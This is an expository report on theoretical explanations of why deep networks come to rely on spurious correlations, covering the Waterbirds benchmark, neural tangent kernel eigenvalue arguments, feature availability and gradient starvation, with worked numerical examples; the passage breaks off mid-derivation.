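# Theoretical explanations of how deep learning models come to depend on spurious correlations

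## What does it mean for a network to depend on a spurious correlation?

A deep learning model is a network of many layers. A training algorithm gradually adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A spurious correlation is a pattern in those examples that occurs with the label but doesn't determine it, such as the scenery behind an animal. Networks often come to rely on such patterns and then fail where the patterns break, even when the same examples contain a reliable feature. Researchers call the unreliable feature a shortcut (or spurious feature) and the reliable one the core feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reports that most authors use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" informally, so we should define them before asking why the dependence arises.

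### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a now-standard test case. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the rest the opposite background. The background is thus a shortcut that a model can use in place of the core feature, the bird itself.

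| Bird | Background | Does the shortcut agree with the label? | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | Yes (majority) | about 1,060 |
| Waterbird | Land | No (minority) | 56 |
| Landbird | Water | No (minority) | about 180 |
| Landbird | Land | Yes (majority) | about 3,500 |

The 56 and the total of 4,795 are published figures, and the other counts are calculated from the percentages. Landbirds make up about 77% of the training images, so a program that always answered "landbird" would be right on that share of them. A program that used only the background would be right on 95%.

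Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image-classification network, pretrained on other photographs, and trained it on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, with the four groups weighted as in the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. Perfect accuracy on the minority training images did not carry over to new images of the same kind. This can happen because the network is overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit every training example, by memorising it if necessary.

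### The formal setting

In this report, x is the input and y is the label, coded as +1 or −1. The value of the shortcut, a, is also +1 or −1, coded so that a = y in most training examples. Each of the four combinations of y and a is a group. Examples with a = y form the majority, and those with a = −y form the minority. The minority share, ρ, is the fraction of training examples in the minority, which is 0.05 in Waterbirds. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses the same four groups and divides the input into a core part, generated from y, and a spurious part, generated from a. Notation varies between papers. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, write λ for the minority share, while Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due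 to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use ρ for the majority share.

The network computes a number f(x), and its prediction is the sign of that number. The margin of an example is m = y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is correct, and larger the more confident the prediction. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for parameters that minimise the average of some loss over all training examples. Two losses recur in the theory:

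- Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further.
- Squared loss, (y − f(x))², equals (1 − m)² because y² = 1. It is zero at a margin of exactly 1 and rises again beyond that.

Gradient descent minimises the average loss. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way. That distance depends on a constant, the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Under logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. Much of the theory relies on this factor, which is near 1 for a badly misclassified example, one half at a margin of zero, and close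 to zero once the margin is large. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have almost no further influence on training.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies. The predictor f(x) = a uses only the shortcut. It is right whenever a = y, so its average accuracy is 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.05, its accuracy is 95% on average, 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. If the correlation reversed after training, so that 95% of examples had a = −y, its average accuracy would fall to 5%.

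A network can also remove most of the training loss using only the background. Suppose the two classes are equally common. A network that outputs zero for everything has a logistic loss of log 2, about 0.69. A network restricted to the shortcut does best with f(x) = a·log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.9a for ρ = 0.05. Its average loss is about 0.20, a little over 70% below the initial loss. The background alone cannot remove the remaining loss, three quarters of which comes from the 5% of examples in the minority.

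Worst-group accuracy is only an indirect sign of dependence, though. A network might do badly on waterbirds on land partly because the training set contains only 56 of them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures dependence more directly. It keeps the spurious part of an input, replaces the core part with an unrelated one, and computes the covariance between the model's output and the original label. If a picture of a boat on blue water still yields the output for "boat" after a truck has replaced the boat, the output must depend on the water. Few papers measure dependence this way, and most of the experimental evidence consists of group accuracies.

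### How the shortcut, the core feature and the label can be related

The same 60% on a worst group can call for quite different explanations, depending on what the training data contain.

**The shortcut adds information.** Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and the shortcut 95% of the time, independently of each other within each class. When the two disagree, the odds that the shortcut is correct are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or nearly five to one. Always following the shortcut therefore gives the highest accuracy on the training distribution, even though it gets every minority example (where the shortcut disagrees with the label) wrong. Training can produce this dependence without being flawed. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* studies a similar setting, in which the noise variance is by default 100 for the core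 feature and 1 for the spurious feature.

**The shortcut and the core feature are perfectly correlated.** Here ρ = 0 and the training set has no minority. A predictor can fit all the training data using either feature, and nothing in the data marks one of them as the core feature. That depends on what the designer wants the network to do on other data. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network, each from ten random initialisations, on images of simple shapes whose colour, shape, scale and orientation all matched the label exactly. When tested on combinations absent from training, the networks almost always followed colour. When colour was left out of the matching features, they followed scale instead. Since the training data favoured none of these features, the consistent preferences must come from the networks and the way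 they train, and following colour can hardly be called an error.

**The shortcut is redundant.** The core feature determines the label, and the shortcut usually, but not always, agrees with the label. Puli and colleagues place Waterbirds here because the bird's body determines the label whatever the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) do the same in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Given the core feature, the label is independent of everything else in the image, so the best predictor on the training distribution does not use the background and remains the best when the backgrounds change.

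Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that most human-labelled datasets belong to the redundant case, because people label a digit by its shape and not its colour. They allow an exception for images in which the object is blurred, since a labeller might then rely on the background. They also point to two versions of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour, that differ in this respect. The digit determines the label in one version. In the other, random noise corrupts the labels, so colour carries information about them that the digit lacks.

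Waterbirds also has labelling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three of the species labelled "waterbird" are really landbirds. Since the error covers whole species, the bird still determines the recorded label, and the dataset arguably stays in the redundant case. However, some predictions scored as errors are correct, because they classify these landbirds as landbirds.

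Not every definition makes these distinctions. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the target beyond the core feature during training, and none during deployment. This fits the informative shortcut well but, taken literally, excludes the background in Waterbirds, which adds no information beyond the core feature even in training. It is more useful here to define a shortcut broadly, as a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it and may fail to predict it elsewhere.

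### Why a redundant shortcut needs an explanation from training

If a shortcut is informative, any method that maximises average accuracy will come to depend on it, whether or not the method uses a neural network. This explanation does not apply if the shortcut is redundant. A change of distribution between training and testing cannot be the root cause in that case either, because a single predictor is optimal on both distributions.

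Nagarajan and colleagues noticed that most earlier theory assumed either that the core feature was only partly predictive, or that the shortcut was fully predictive and also simpler in form. They constructed tasks in which a straight boundary in the core feature separates the classes perfectly and the shortcut matches the label only some of the time. Linear classifiers still came to depend on the shortcut. In a task that used handwritten digits with an added two-valued "background colour", accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed fell steadily as the correlation in training grew stronger.

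Their smallest example has an input with two coordinates, the core feature (equal to y) and the shortcut (equal to a). A linear classifier gives them weights w_c and w_s. The margin is w_c + w_s on the majority and w_c − w_s on the minority, so every classifier with w_c greater than the absolute value of w_s gets all the examples right. Scaling up the weights of any such classifier brings its logistic loss towards zero, so the loss alone does not determine that w_s should be 0. Gradient descent on logistic loss does tend towards w_s = 0, which gives the largest minimum margin for a weight vector of fixed length, but it does so extremely slowly. In the experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, a shortcut weight remained after long training, and it was larger when the correlation was stronger.

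The leftover weight on the shortcut doesn't change any prediction on these four points. It can cause errors when the shortcut takes a more extreme value at test time than it had in training, or when the core signal in a new example is weak. The example shows that the explanation has to come from the path gradient descent takes, how long it runs, and, for less tidy data, the particular finite sample it runs on.

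I would not draw the line between informative and redundant shortcuts too sharply, however.

Midway through training, a network may extract the bird's species only imperfectly, so the background still adds information. A shortcut that is redundant given the rest of the image can therefore still be useful to the network, depending on what it has learned so far.

### Two meanings of "bias amplification"

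Researchers use "bias amplification" in two ways. One is to name an effect in which a trained model relies on a correlation more than the correlation's strength in the data warrants. For example, if 95% of the training pictures with water show waterbirds, and the model answers "waterbird" for 98% of similar new pictures with water, it has exaggerated the correlation.

"Bias amplification" can also mean something engineers do on purpose. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) proposes a two-stage method, BAM. The first stage deliberately makes a model more dependent on the shortcut, so that the training examples it misclassifies (the error set) can stand in for the minority group. The second stage gives those examples extra weight. This way, nobody has to label the background of each training image. A method like this is a bias amplification scheme.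 It is separate from the effect, which can occur without anyone intending it, and it can produce a useful error set whether or not ordinary training exaggerates the correlation.

### What a theory has to answer

Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest that a network may learn to use the background of an image before the bird in it. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, their network had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% accuracy on its worst group. After 300 passes with the same settings, these figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. This is not clean evidence, because waterbirds are also the rarer class. A barely trained network would tend to call a waterbird on land a landbird both because of the background and because landbirds are more common.

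If the network does learn the shortcut first, this might only delay learning the core feature, or it might remove most of the error that would have driven the network to learn that feature. At the end of training, when the loss is close to zero, the network may have replaced the shortcut with the core feature, kept both, or memorised the minority examples without ever learning the core feature.

Existing remedies rely on assumptions about how networks learn shortcuts. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the first one's errors. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this relies on the network learning the shortcut faster than the intended feature, while Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, relies on the network having learned both. They argue that neither assumption has a theoretical justification yet.

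The last question is whether this process can be used to reduce the dependence, as bias amplification schemes try to do. For this to work, the first model must learn the shortcut first, its errors must coincide closely enough with the minority examples, and training on those errors must reduce the dependence instead of moving it to something else. Li and colleagues support their scheme with experiments and leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

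## Why does a network often learn the shortcut first?

Sagawa and colleagues' early results on Waterbirds suggest that a network needs less training to use the background than to use the bird. To explain this difference early in training, most theories approximate the network by a model that is linear in its parameters, because gradient descent on such a model has an exact solution.

### How quickly training removes each part of the error

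A training step that changes the network's output on one example usually changes it on others too. We can measure this coupling between two inputs x and x′ by k(x, x′), the inner product of the output's gradients at x and x′ with respect to all the network's parameters. If k is large and positive, a step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. Two photographs of lakes might be coupled this way even if they show different birds. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the matrix K of these inner products for all pairs of training examples.

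K normally changes during training. In a sufficiently wide network, though, each parameter moves so little that K stays close to its initial value. Assume that K is constant and that the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Let r be the vector of errors, y − f(x), with one entry per training example. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the errors follow

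dr/dt = −ηKr,

where η is the learning rate. An eigenvector v of K is a pattern of values across the training examples that multiplication by K only rescales: Kv = κv, where κ is the eigenvalue. The part of the error along v therefore shrinks on its own, at a rate that depends on κ:

⟨v, r(t)⟩ = e^(−ηκt) ⟨v, r(0)⟩.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the training of overparameterised networks decomposes in this way, and that each eigenfunction (the counterpart of an eigenvector for a continuous range of inputs) has its own convergence rate.

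If two eigenvectors have eigenvalues 10 and 1, and η = 1, then at t = 0.3 only 5% of the original error remains along the first, but 74% remains along the second. The error along the second doesn't fall to 5% until t = 3.

Suppose the eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 is the shortcut a, and the rest of the label lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. If the minority share is ρ = 0.05, the average of y·a is 1 − 2ρ = 0.9, so the label splits into 0.9a and a remainder, y − 0.9a. The remainder is 0.1y on the majority and 1.9y on the minority. If the output starts at zero, the margin is 0.9(1 − e^(−10t)) + 0.1(1 − e^(−t)) on the majority and −0.9(1 − e^(−10t)) + 1.9(1 − e^(−t)) on the minority.

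| Training time t | Error left, eigenvalue 10 | Error left, eigenvalue 1 | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 90% | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 74% | 0.88 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 61% | 0.93 | −0.15 |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 37% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 3 | about 0 | 5% | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Training at first worsens the model's predictions on the minority examples. The model starts to classify them correctly only at about t = 0.64, when it has almost finished learning the majority examples. The slow pattern need not come from the core feature, because a network that memorised the minority examples one by one could produce the same values on the training set.

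### What gives the shortcut a large eigenvalue?

The calculation above assumed that the shortcut had the larger eigenvalue. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derive the eigenvalues for a linear network, whose kernel is the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩ up to a constant. Their data come from a Gaussian mixture in which cluster k contains a share π_k of the examples, scattered around a mean μ_k with variance σ_k² in every direction. One cluster might be the waterbirds on water.

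With this kernel every eigenfunction has the form x·v for some fixed direction v. Averaging ⟨x, x′⟩(x′·v) over the data gives x·(Mv), where M is the average of x′x′ᵀ, so v has to be an eigenvector of

M = (Σ π_k σ_k²) I + Σ π_k μ_k μ_kᵀ.

They state this in Proposition 3.1. A direction perpendicular to every cluster mean has eigenvalue Σ π_k σ_k², the average noise variance. Directions aligned with the means have larger eigenvalues, and the increase is greater for clusters with more examples. For instance, suppose four clusters have perpendicular means of length 1 and noise variance 0.1, with 47.5% of the examples in each of two majority clusters and 2.5% in each of two minority clusters. The eigenvalues are then 0.575 for the majority directions and 0.125 for the minority directions, so the network fits the majority clusters 4.6 times as fast.

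However, cluster size explains only why the network fits majority examples early, not why it uses the background to do so, because the core feature and the shortcut agree on those examples. Suppose each input is y·c + a·s plus noise, where the core vector c and the shortcut vector s are perpendicular and both have length 1. With ρ = 0.05, the fast direction is c + s, with eigenvalue 1.9 plus the noise variance, and the slow one is c − s, with eigenvalue 0.1 plus the noise variance. The fast direction uses the bird and the background equally, so its output on a minority example is zero apart from noise. It would tilt towards the background only if s were longer than c.

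Lim and colleagues also note that if two clusters with different labels have nearly the same mean, the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on water would be an example if the water dominates the image.

### Measuring availability in networks that are not linear

To test the idea on real images, Lim and colleagues defined two measures for any labelling g of the training examples by +1 and −1, such as "red digit or blue digit". Predictability is the average of y·g. (The values they list look like plain match rates, which are a little higher.) Availability is

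gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of g lies along each eigenvector, and rescaled so that it cannot exceed 1. If the kernel in the worked example has only those two eigenvectors, the shortcut has an availability of 0.995 and the true label has 0.82. The true label scores well because most of it lies along the shortcut. Even a strong preference for the shortcut may therefore show up as a modest gap.

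They trained a two-layer network of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, on two sets of handwritten digits, Colored MNIST and Patched-MNIST. In Patched-MNIST, a small patch in the corner marks 95% of one class and 5% of the other. They also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond hair and gender is a shortcut. They computed K from 500 random training images. With squared loss, after 1,000 updates, the shortcut label's availability exceeded the true label's by 0.083 on Colored MNIST, 0.026 on CelebA, 0.018 on Waterbirds and 0.012 on Patched-MNIST. The variation over five runs was below 0.01 on every dataset. With logistic loss, they report a gap of 0.015 on Waterbirds and a variation of 0.045, so the result, taken at face value, is inconclusive.

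The Waterbirds result is also partly circular, because Lim and colleagues built the shortcut label to match which groups the trained network mostly called "waterbird". They labelled waterbirds on water +1 and everything else −1. This label depends on the bird as well as the background, and it assigns slightly more images to the common class than the true label does.

They did try the background itself as the label, using smaller birds and a ResNet-18 without pretraining. The background's availability was lower than the true label's, and the network learned it more slowly at first, although the final predictions on test images were closer to the background than to the bird. The network began by predicting "landbird" for every image, so at least in this experiment, it picked up the imbalance between the classes before either feature. The same complication makes Sagawa and colleagues' early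 accuracies hard to interpret.

Other results fit the account better. Enlarging the patch in Patched-MNIST from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels raised the availability of the shortcut label. When a ResNet-18 without pretraining was trained to tell dogs from cats, with coat colour as the shortcut, the shortcut label had higher availability than the true label both early and late in training. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, reversed this, and the network then relied more on the true label. The eigenvalue account is compatible with both outcomes but does not predict them, because it takes the kernel as given.

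### Predictivity against availability

Clustered photographs mix several influences. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues built artificial data in which they could separately vary two of them, a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input).

Each example has two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, both drawn from bell curves whose centres depend on the label. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time, and that of the shortcut number matches it less often or, in some experiments, equally often. The procedure multiplies each number by its own scale factor, places it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and adds the two resulting vectors. A larger scale makes a feature more available. The procedure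 can also pass a feature through random nonlinear layers, which the network has to undo to recover the feature.

Because the features are noisy, even the best possible classifier makes some use of the shortcut. The researchers therefore compared each network with an optimal linear classifier. They tested both on a grid of 900 points and measured how much more closely each one's answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. The "shortcut bias" is the network's score on this measure minus the optimal classifier's.

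An eight-layer ReLU network relied more on the larger-scale feature when the two features were equally predictive. If the difference in scale was large enough, it relied more on the shortcut even when the core feature was more predictive. When the shortcut had 64 times the scale of the core feature and a predictivity of 85%, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Linear networks with one hidden layer showed relatively little bias, but networks with a single layer of ReLU or tanh units showed a clear bias.

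Despite an apparent conflict, that last finding is compatible with Lim and colleagues' theorem about linear networks, because the two results concern different stages of training. A feature's scale affects how soon a linear network learns it, but not the classifier that least squares finally reaches, because the weights can compensate for any rescaling of the inputs. A linear network can thus learn the shortcut first and still end up without an excessive preference for it.

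For networks with a hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues offer a kernel argument. Let A₁ and A₂ be the scales of the two features and μ₁ and μ₂ the distances of their class centres from zero, which grow with predictivity. They rescale one feature slightly, refit the kernel predictor, and measure how its alignment with the original predictor changes. In the linear kernel, the sensitivity to the two features is always equal. In the ReLU kernel, the first eight derivatives of the alignment are equal as well, and the ninth differs by an amount proportional to

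(A₁A₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (A₁²μ₁² − A₂²μ₂²).

The predictor is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and centre distance. If two features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one. For a core feature with 90% predictivity and a shortcut with 85%, the centre distances are about 1.28 and 1.04, so the predictor is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's scale is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's.

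I would not rely heavily on this theorem. A difference that first appears in the ninth derivative shows the direction of a preference but almost nothing about its size. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and treats each class as a very tight cluster, an assumption that Lim and colleagues call "somewhat risky" because real clusters are spread out. The experiments are stronger evidence that nonlinearity matters.

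Experiments on images gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. In Waterbirds images, they fixed the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour restored some of that accuracy. The background fills most of a photograph, which may give it the extra advantage that cluster size alone could not provide.

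### When the network's output separates the groups

In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about the groups and used it in a method called SPARE. In the theorem, each input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a shortcut vector v_s and random noise, and all the core and shortcut vectors are perpendicular to one another. The network has two layers and finite width, and gradient descent trains it on squared loss.

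The proof builds on an earlier result that such a network stays close to a linear model in the first phase of training. If the classes are balanced and both have the same minority share, the margins during this phase are, up to noise and small errors, proportional to

t(‖v_c‖² + (1 − 2ρ)‖v_s‖²) on the majority and t(‖v_c‖² − (1 − 2ρ)‖v_s‖²) on the minority.

The separability result (Corollary 4.2) follows from the gap between these expressions. Let K be the size of the smallest majority group, k the size of the largest minority group, n the number of examples and d the input dimension. Up to noise, the output for the class labelled +1 is at least B + D on a majority example and at most B − D on a minority example whose background is typical of the other class. B is the same for the whole class, and D is proportional to t‖v_s‖²(K − k)/(nd). The signs reverse for the other class. With high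 probability, this holds for all but a fraction of the training examples, and that fraction shrinks as d grows.

The network can classify both groups correctly even when a clustering program could tell them apart. For example, if v_c and v_s have equal length and ρ = 0.05, the majority and minority margins are in the ratio 1.9 to 0.1. When the noise is small, this gap is enough to separate the groups, but both margins are still positive. Minority margins are negative only if (1 − 2ρ)‖v_s‖² exceeds ‖v_c‖².

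The result depends on substantial assumptions. The width and the number of examples must both be at least d^(1+α), for some constant α between 0 and 1/4, and the learning rate η must be small compared with d. The result covers training times up to a constant multiple of √(d^(1−α)/η). The activation function must be smooth or piecewise linear, and the initial weights must come in pairs that cancel, so that the output starts at zero. Inputs must have length close to √d and be nearly perpendicular to one another, and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between them must be of order n. About half the examples share a shortcut vector, which by itself raises this eigenvalue to roughly n‖v_s‖²/2, so ‖v_s‖² must stay bounded while the squared length of the whole input grows with d. The shortcut must therefore be a weak signal shared by inputs that otherwise have little in common.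 Photographs with similar backgrounds probably don't meet this condition, at least as raw pixels.

The experiments suggest that the pattern extends beyond these conditions. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour matched the class for 99.5% of the training digits, Yang and colleagues found that colour almost completely determined a small convolutional network's output up to the second pass through the data. Early in training on Waterbirds, removing the bird from an image barely changed the network's output, while removing the background changed it a great deal. These results are more direct evidence of what the network relies on than group accuracies are.

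Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, arrive at the same inequality for logistic loss. They assume that separate sets of parameters process the core and the shortcut, with the fixed kernel

k(x, x′) = β_c·y·y′ + β_s·a·a′,

where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the two features. At the start, every example has a weight of one half in the gradient, on average over random initialisations. The core part of the output therefore moves towards y at speed β_c/2, and the shortcut part moves towards a at speed β_s(1 − 2ρ)/2. Expected minority margins go negative if β_s(1 − 2ρ) > β_c, and remain so for some initial period of unspecified length. With ρ = 0.05, the shortcut has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. With ρ = 0.25 it has to be twice as strong, and with ρ = 0.5 no strength is enough.

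This makes the competition easy to see, but it reduces the whole difficulty of recognising a bird to a single number, β_c, because the kernel already contains a feature equal to y. Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a ResNet-50 on landbirds over land and found that its response to the background alone levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

### What counts as a simple feature?

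Researchers often summarise this by saying that networks learn simple features first. But they mean different things by "simple", and the simpler of two features under one meaning can be the more complex under another.

Cao and colleagues treat low-degree functions as simple. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a wide network learns the low-degree spherical harmonics (roughly, the smoother polynomial patterns on the sphere) before the high-degree ones. Related work uses the term "low frequency" for functions where the desired output changes slowly as the input changes. Frequency here describes the function, not the image, so a finely textured background is not necessarily a high-frequency feature. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the disadvantage of high frequencies grows polynomially for kernels of ReLU networks but exponentially for infinitely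 smooth activations. How much simpler one feature is than another therefore depends on the network.

The order in which a network learns features also depends on the data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that very deep networks close to their linearisation first learn the main directions of variation in the dataset, and that they start with low frequencies only when the data favour them. In its one-dimensional example, the inputs pass through a layer of random waves. If the frequencies of these waves centre on a non-zero value, the network learns functions near that frequency before it learns lower-frequency ones.

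Degree and scale can also have opposite effects on how fast a function is learned. For example, suppose the kernel is ⟨x, x′⟩ + ⟨x, x′⟩² and the inputs have three independent coordinates, one equal to ±0.1 and the other two equal to ±1. The sign of the small coordinate is a linear function with eigenvalue 0.01, while the product of the two large coordinates has degree two and eigenvalue 2. Training reduces the error along the product 200 times as fast as the error along the sign, even though the product is more complex as measured by degree.

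Yang and colleagues call a feature simple if the noise along it is small compared with its length (a low noise-to-signal ratio). They prove that once the linear approximation has converged, a shortcut with a much lower ratio than the core feature dominates the output on majority examples, provided that the classes are balanced and the minority is a vanishing share of the data. But the speed of learning in the first phase depends on length, not on this ratio. Suppose the core vector has length 1 and noise 0.1, while the shortcut vector has length 3 and noise 0.9. With ρ = 0.05, the shortcut's contribution initially grows about eight times as fast. However, the core feature has the lower ratio (0.1 against 0.3), and a least-squares fit to the majority alone takes about 90% of its output from the core feature.

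The claim that a network is biased towards simple features predicts very little without a specific measure of simplicity, and the right measure depends on the stage of training. Theorems about networks that learn their own features use another measure, the complexity of a Boolean function. In the linearised theory, the kernel eigenvalues and the share of the label along each eigenvector determine which features the network learns first. Other measures of simplicity are useful to the extent that they predict these quantities for a given network and dataset.

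### What a fixed kernel leaves out

With a fixed kernel, the speed at which a network learns each pattern is set before training begins, but real networks also change the patterns as they train. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) shows that the eigenvalues of the current kernel act as separate learning rates for its eigenfunctions, and tracks how these eigenfunctions evolve during training. A network that gradually builds a detector for beaks or webbed feet makes the core feature more available, which a constant K cannot represent. For the same reason, Lim and colleagues' measurements on trained networks test the link between eigenvalues and shortcuts but do not show that a fixed kernel governs training.

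In the linearised model with squared loss, the error along each eigenvector of the kernel shrinks independently. Learning the shortcut does not change how fast the error shrinks along any other eigenvector, so the model can explain a delay in learning the core feature but not any interference with it. Logistic loss removes this independence even when the kernel is constant, because each example's weight in the gradient is 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin, and this weight falls as the shortcut raises m.

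## How does a learned shortcut hold back the core feature?

Once a network trained with logistic loss has learned the shortcut, most examples contribute little to the gradient, so they do little to make the network learn the core feature. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the same name for a different problem, which arises in reinforcement learning of language models when the sampled answers to a prompt all succeed or all fail.

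### How the shortcut changes each example's weight

Suppose the network's output is f(x) = c·y + s·a, where c is the contribution of the core feature, s is that of the shortcut, and both start at zero. The margin m is c + s on majority examples and c − s on minority examples. Every example pushes c up in proportion to its weight, 1/(1 + e^m), so the gradient for c is the average weight. Majority examples also push s up, while minority examples push it down.

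Suppose the shortcut is so much more available that the network learns it before c changes. With ρ = 0.05, s stops growing when the gradients from the two groups cancel, at s = log 19 ≈ 2.94.

| Group | Share of examples | Weight at the start | Weight at s = log 19 | Push on c at the start | Push on c at s = log 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.0475 |
| Minority | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.0475 |
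| All | 1 | | | 0.5 | 0.095 |

The gradient for the core feature has fallen to 19% of its initial value. The whole drop comes from majority examples, since the weight of each minority example has nearly doubled. The minority supplied 5% of the gradient at the start and now supplies half. For a minority share of ρ, the gradient falls to 4ρ(1 − ρ) of its initial value, which is about 4% when ρ = 0.01.

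*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) contains a similar calculation for an idealised network with separate core and shortcut parts. As the network's outputs grow, the gradients from correctly classified majority examples vanish for both parts.

### A common feature and a rare one

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a slightly different situation, in which every example of one class contains a common feature and a fraction q also contain a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either one identifies the class.

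They studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights that a hidden unit gives to the common and rare features, and z is the unit's output weight, training changes them at the rates

w₁′ = qz/(1 + e^(z(w₁ + w₂))) + (1 − q)z/(1 + e^(zw₁)),

w₂′ = qz/(1 + e^(z(w₁ + w₂))).

The common feature appears in the denominator for the rare one, so learning the common feature slows learning of the rare one. As a result, w₂ can never exceed q·w₁ if it starts below that level. If q = 0.1 and training stops once the network is 99% confident on every example of the class, its confidence on an input with only the rare feature is at most 61%. Training to 99.99% confidence raises this limit only to 72%.

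The proof needs strong assumptions: inputs from the same class have positive inner products, inputs from different classes do not, and each hidden unit initially responds to just one class. The bound is also weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. Even if every example kept the same weight throughout training, the rare feature would grow only q times as fast, because only a fraction q of the examples contain it. Rarity alone therefore gives w₂ = q·w₁. Starvation lowers w₂ further, but the theorem does not specify by how much.

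Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats after brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat ones. It scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The network clearly relied on brightness. The accuracies do not show whether it learned nothing about the animals' shapes or learned something about them that brightness outweighed.

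### Starvation at the end of training

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. They assumed a very wide network that stays close to its linearisation, and added weight decay to the logistic loss. Weight decay is a penalty of τ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters, where τ sets its strength.

The "features" in this analysis are mathematical directions, not objects such as birds or backgrounds. They come from the singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, of a matrix in which each row is the gradient of the network's output on one training example, multiplied by that example's label. Column j of V is feature j, and the jth diagonal entry of S is its strength, s_j. The entries of U give the weight of each feature in each example. The squared strengths s_j² are the eigenvalues of the NTK. The network's response to feature j, z_j, is the sum of the examples'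 margins weighted by column j of U.

The next step is to rewrite the loss so that the unknowns are the weights of the examples. For any margin m,

log(1 + e^(−m)) = max over α of [H(α) − αm],

where α lies between 0 and 1 and H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α). The maximum is at α = 1/(1 + e^m), which is exactly the example's weight in the gradient. Given a set of weights, the best parameters have a simple formula, and substituting it leaves a problem in the weights alone (the dual problem). Gradient ascent on this problem follows

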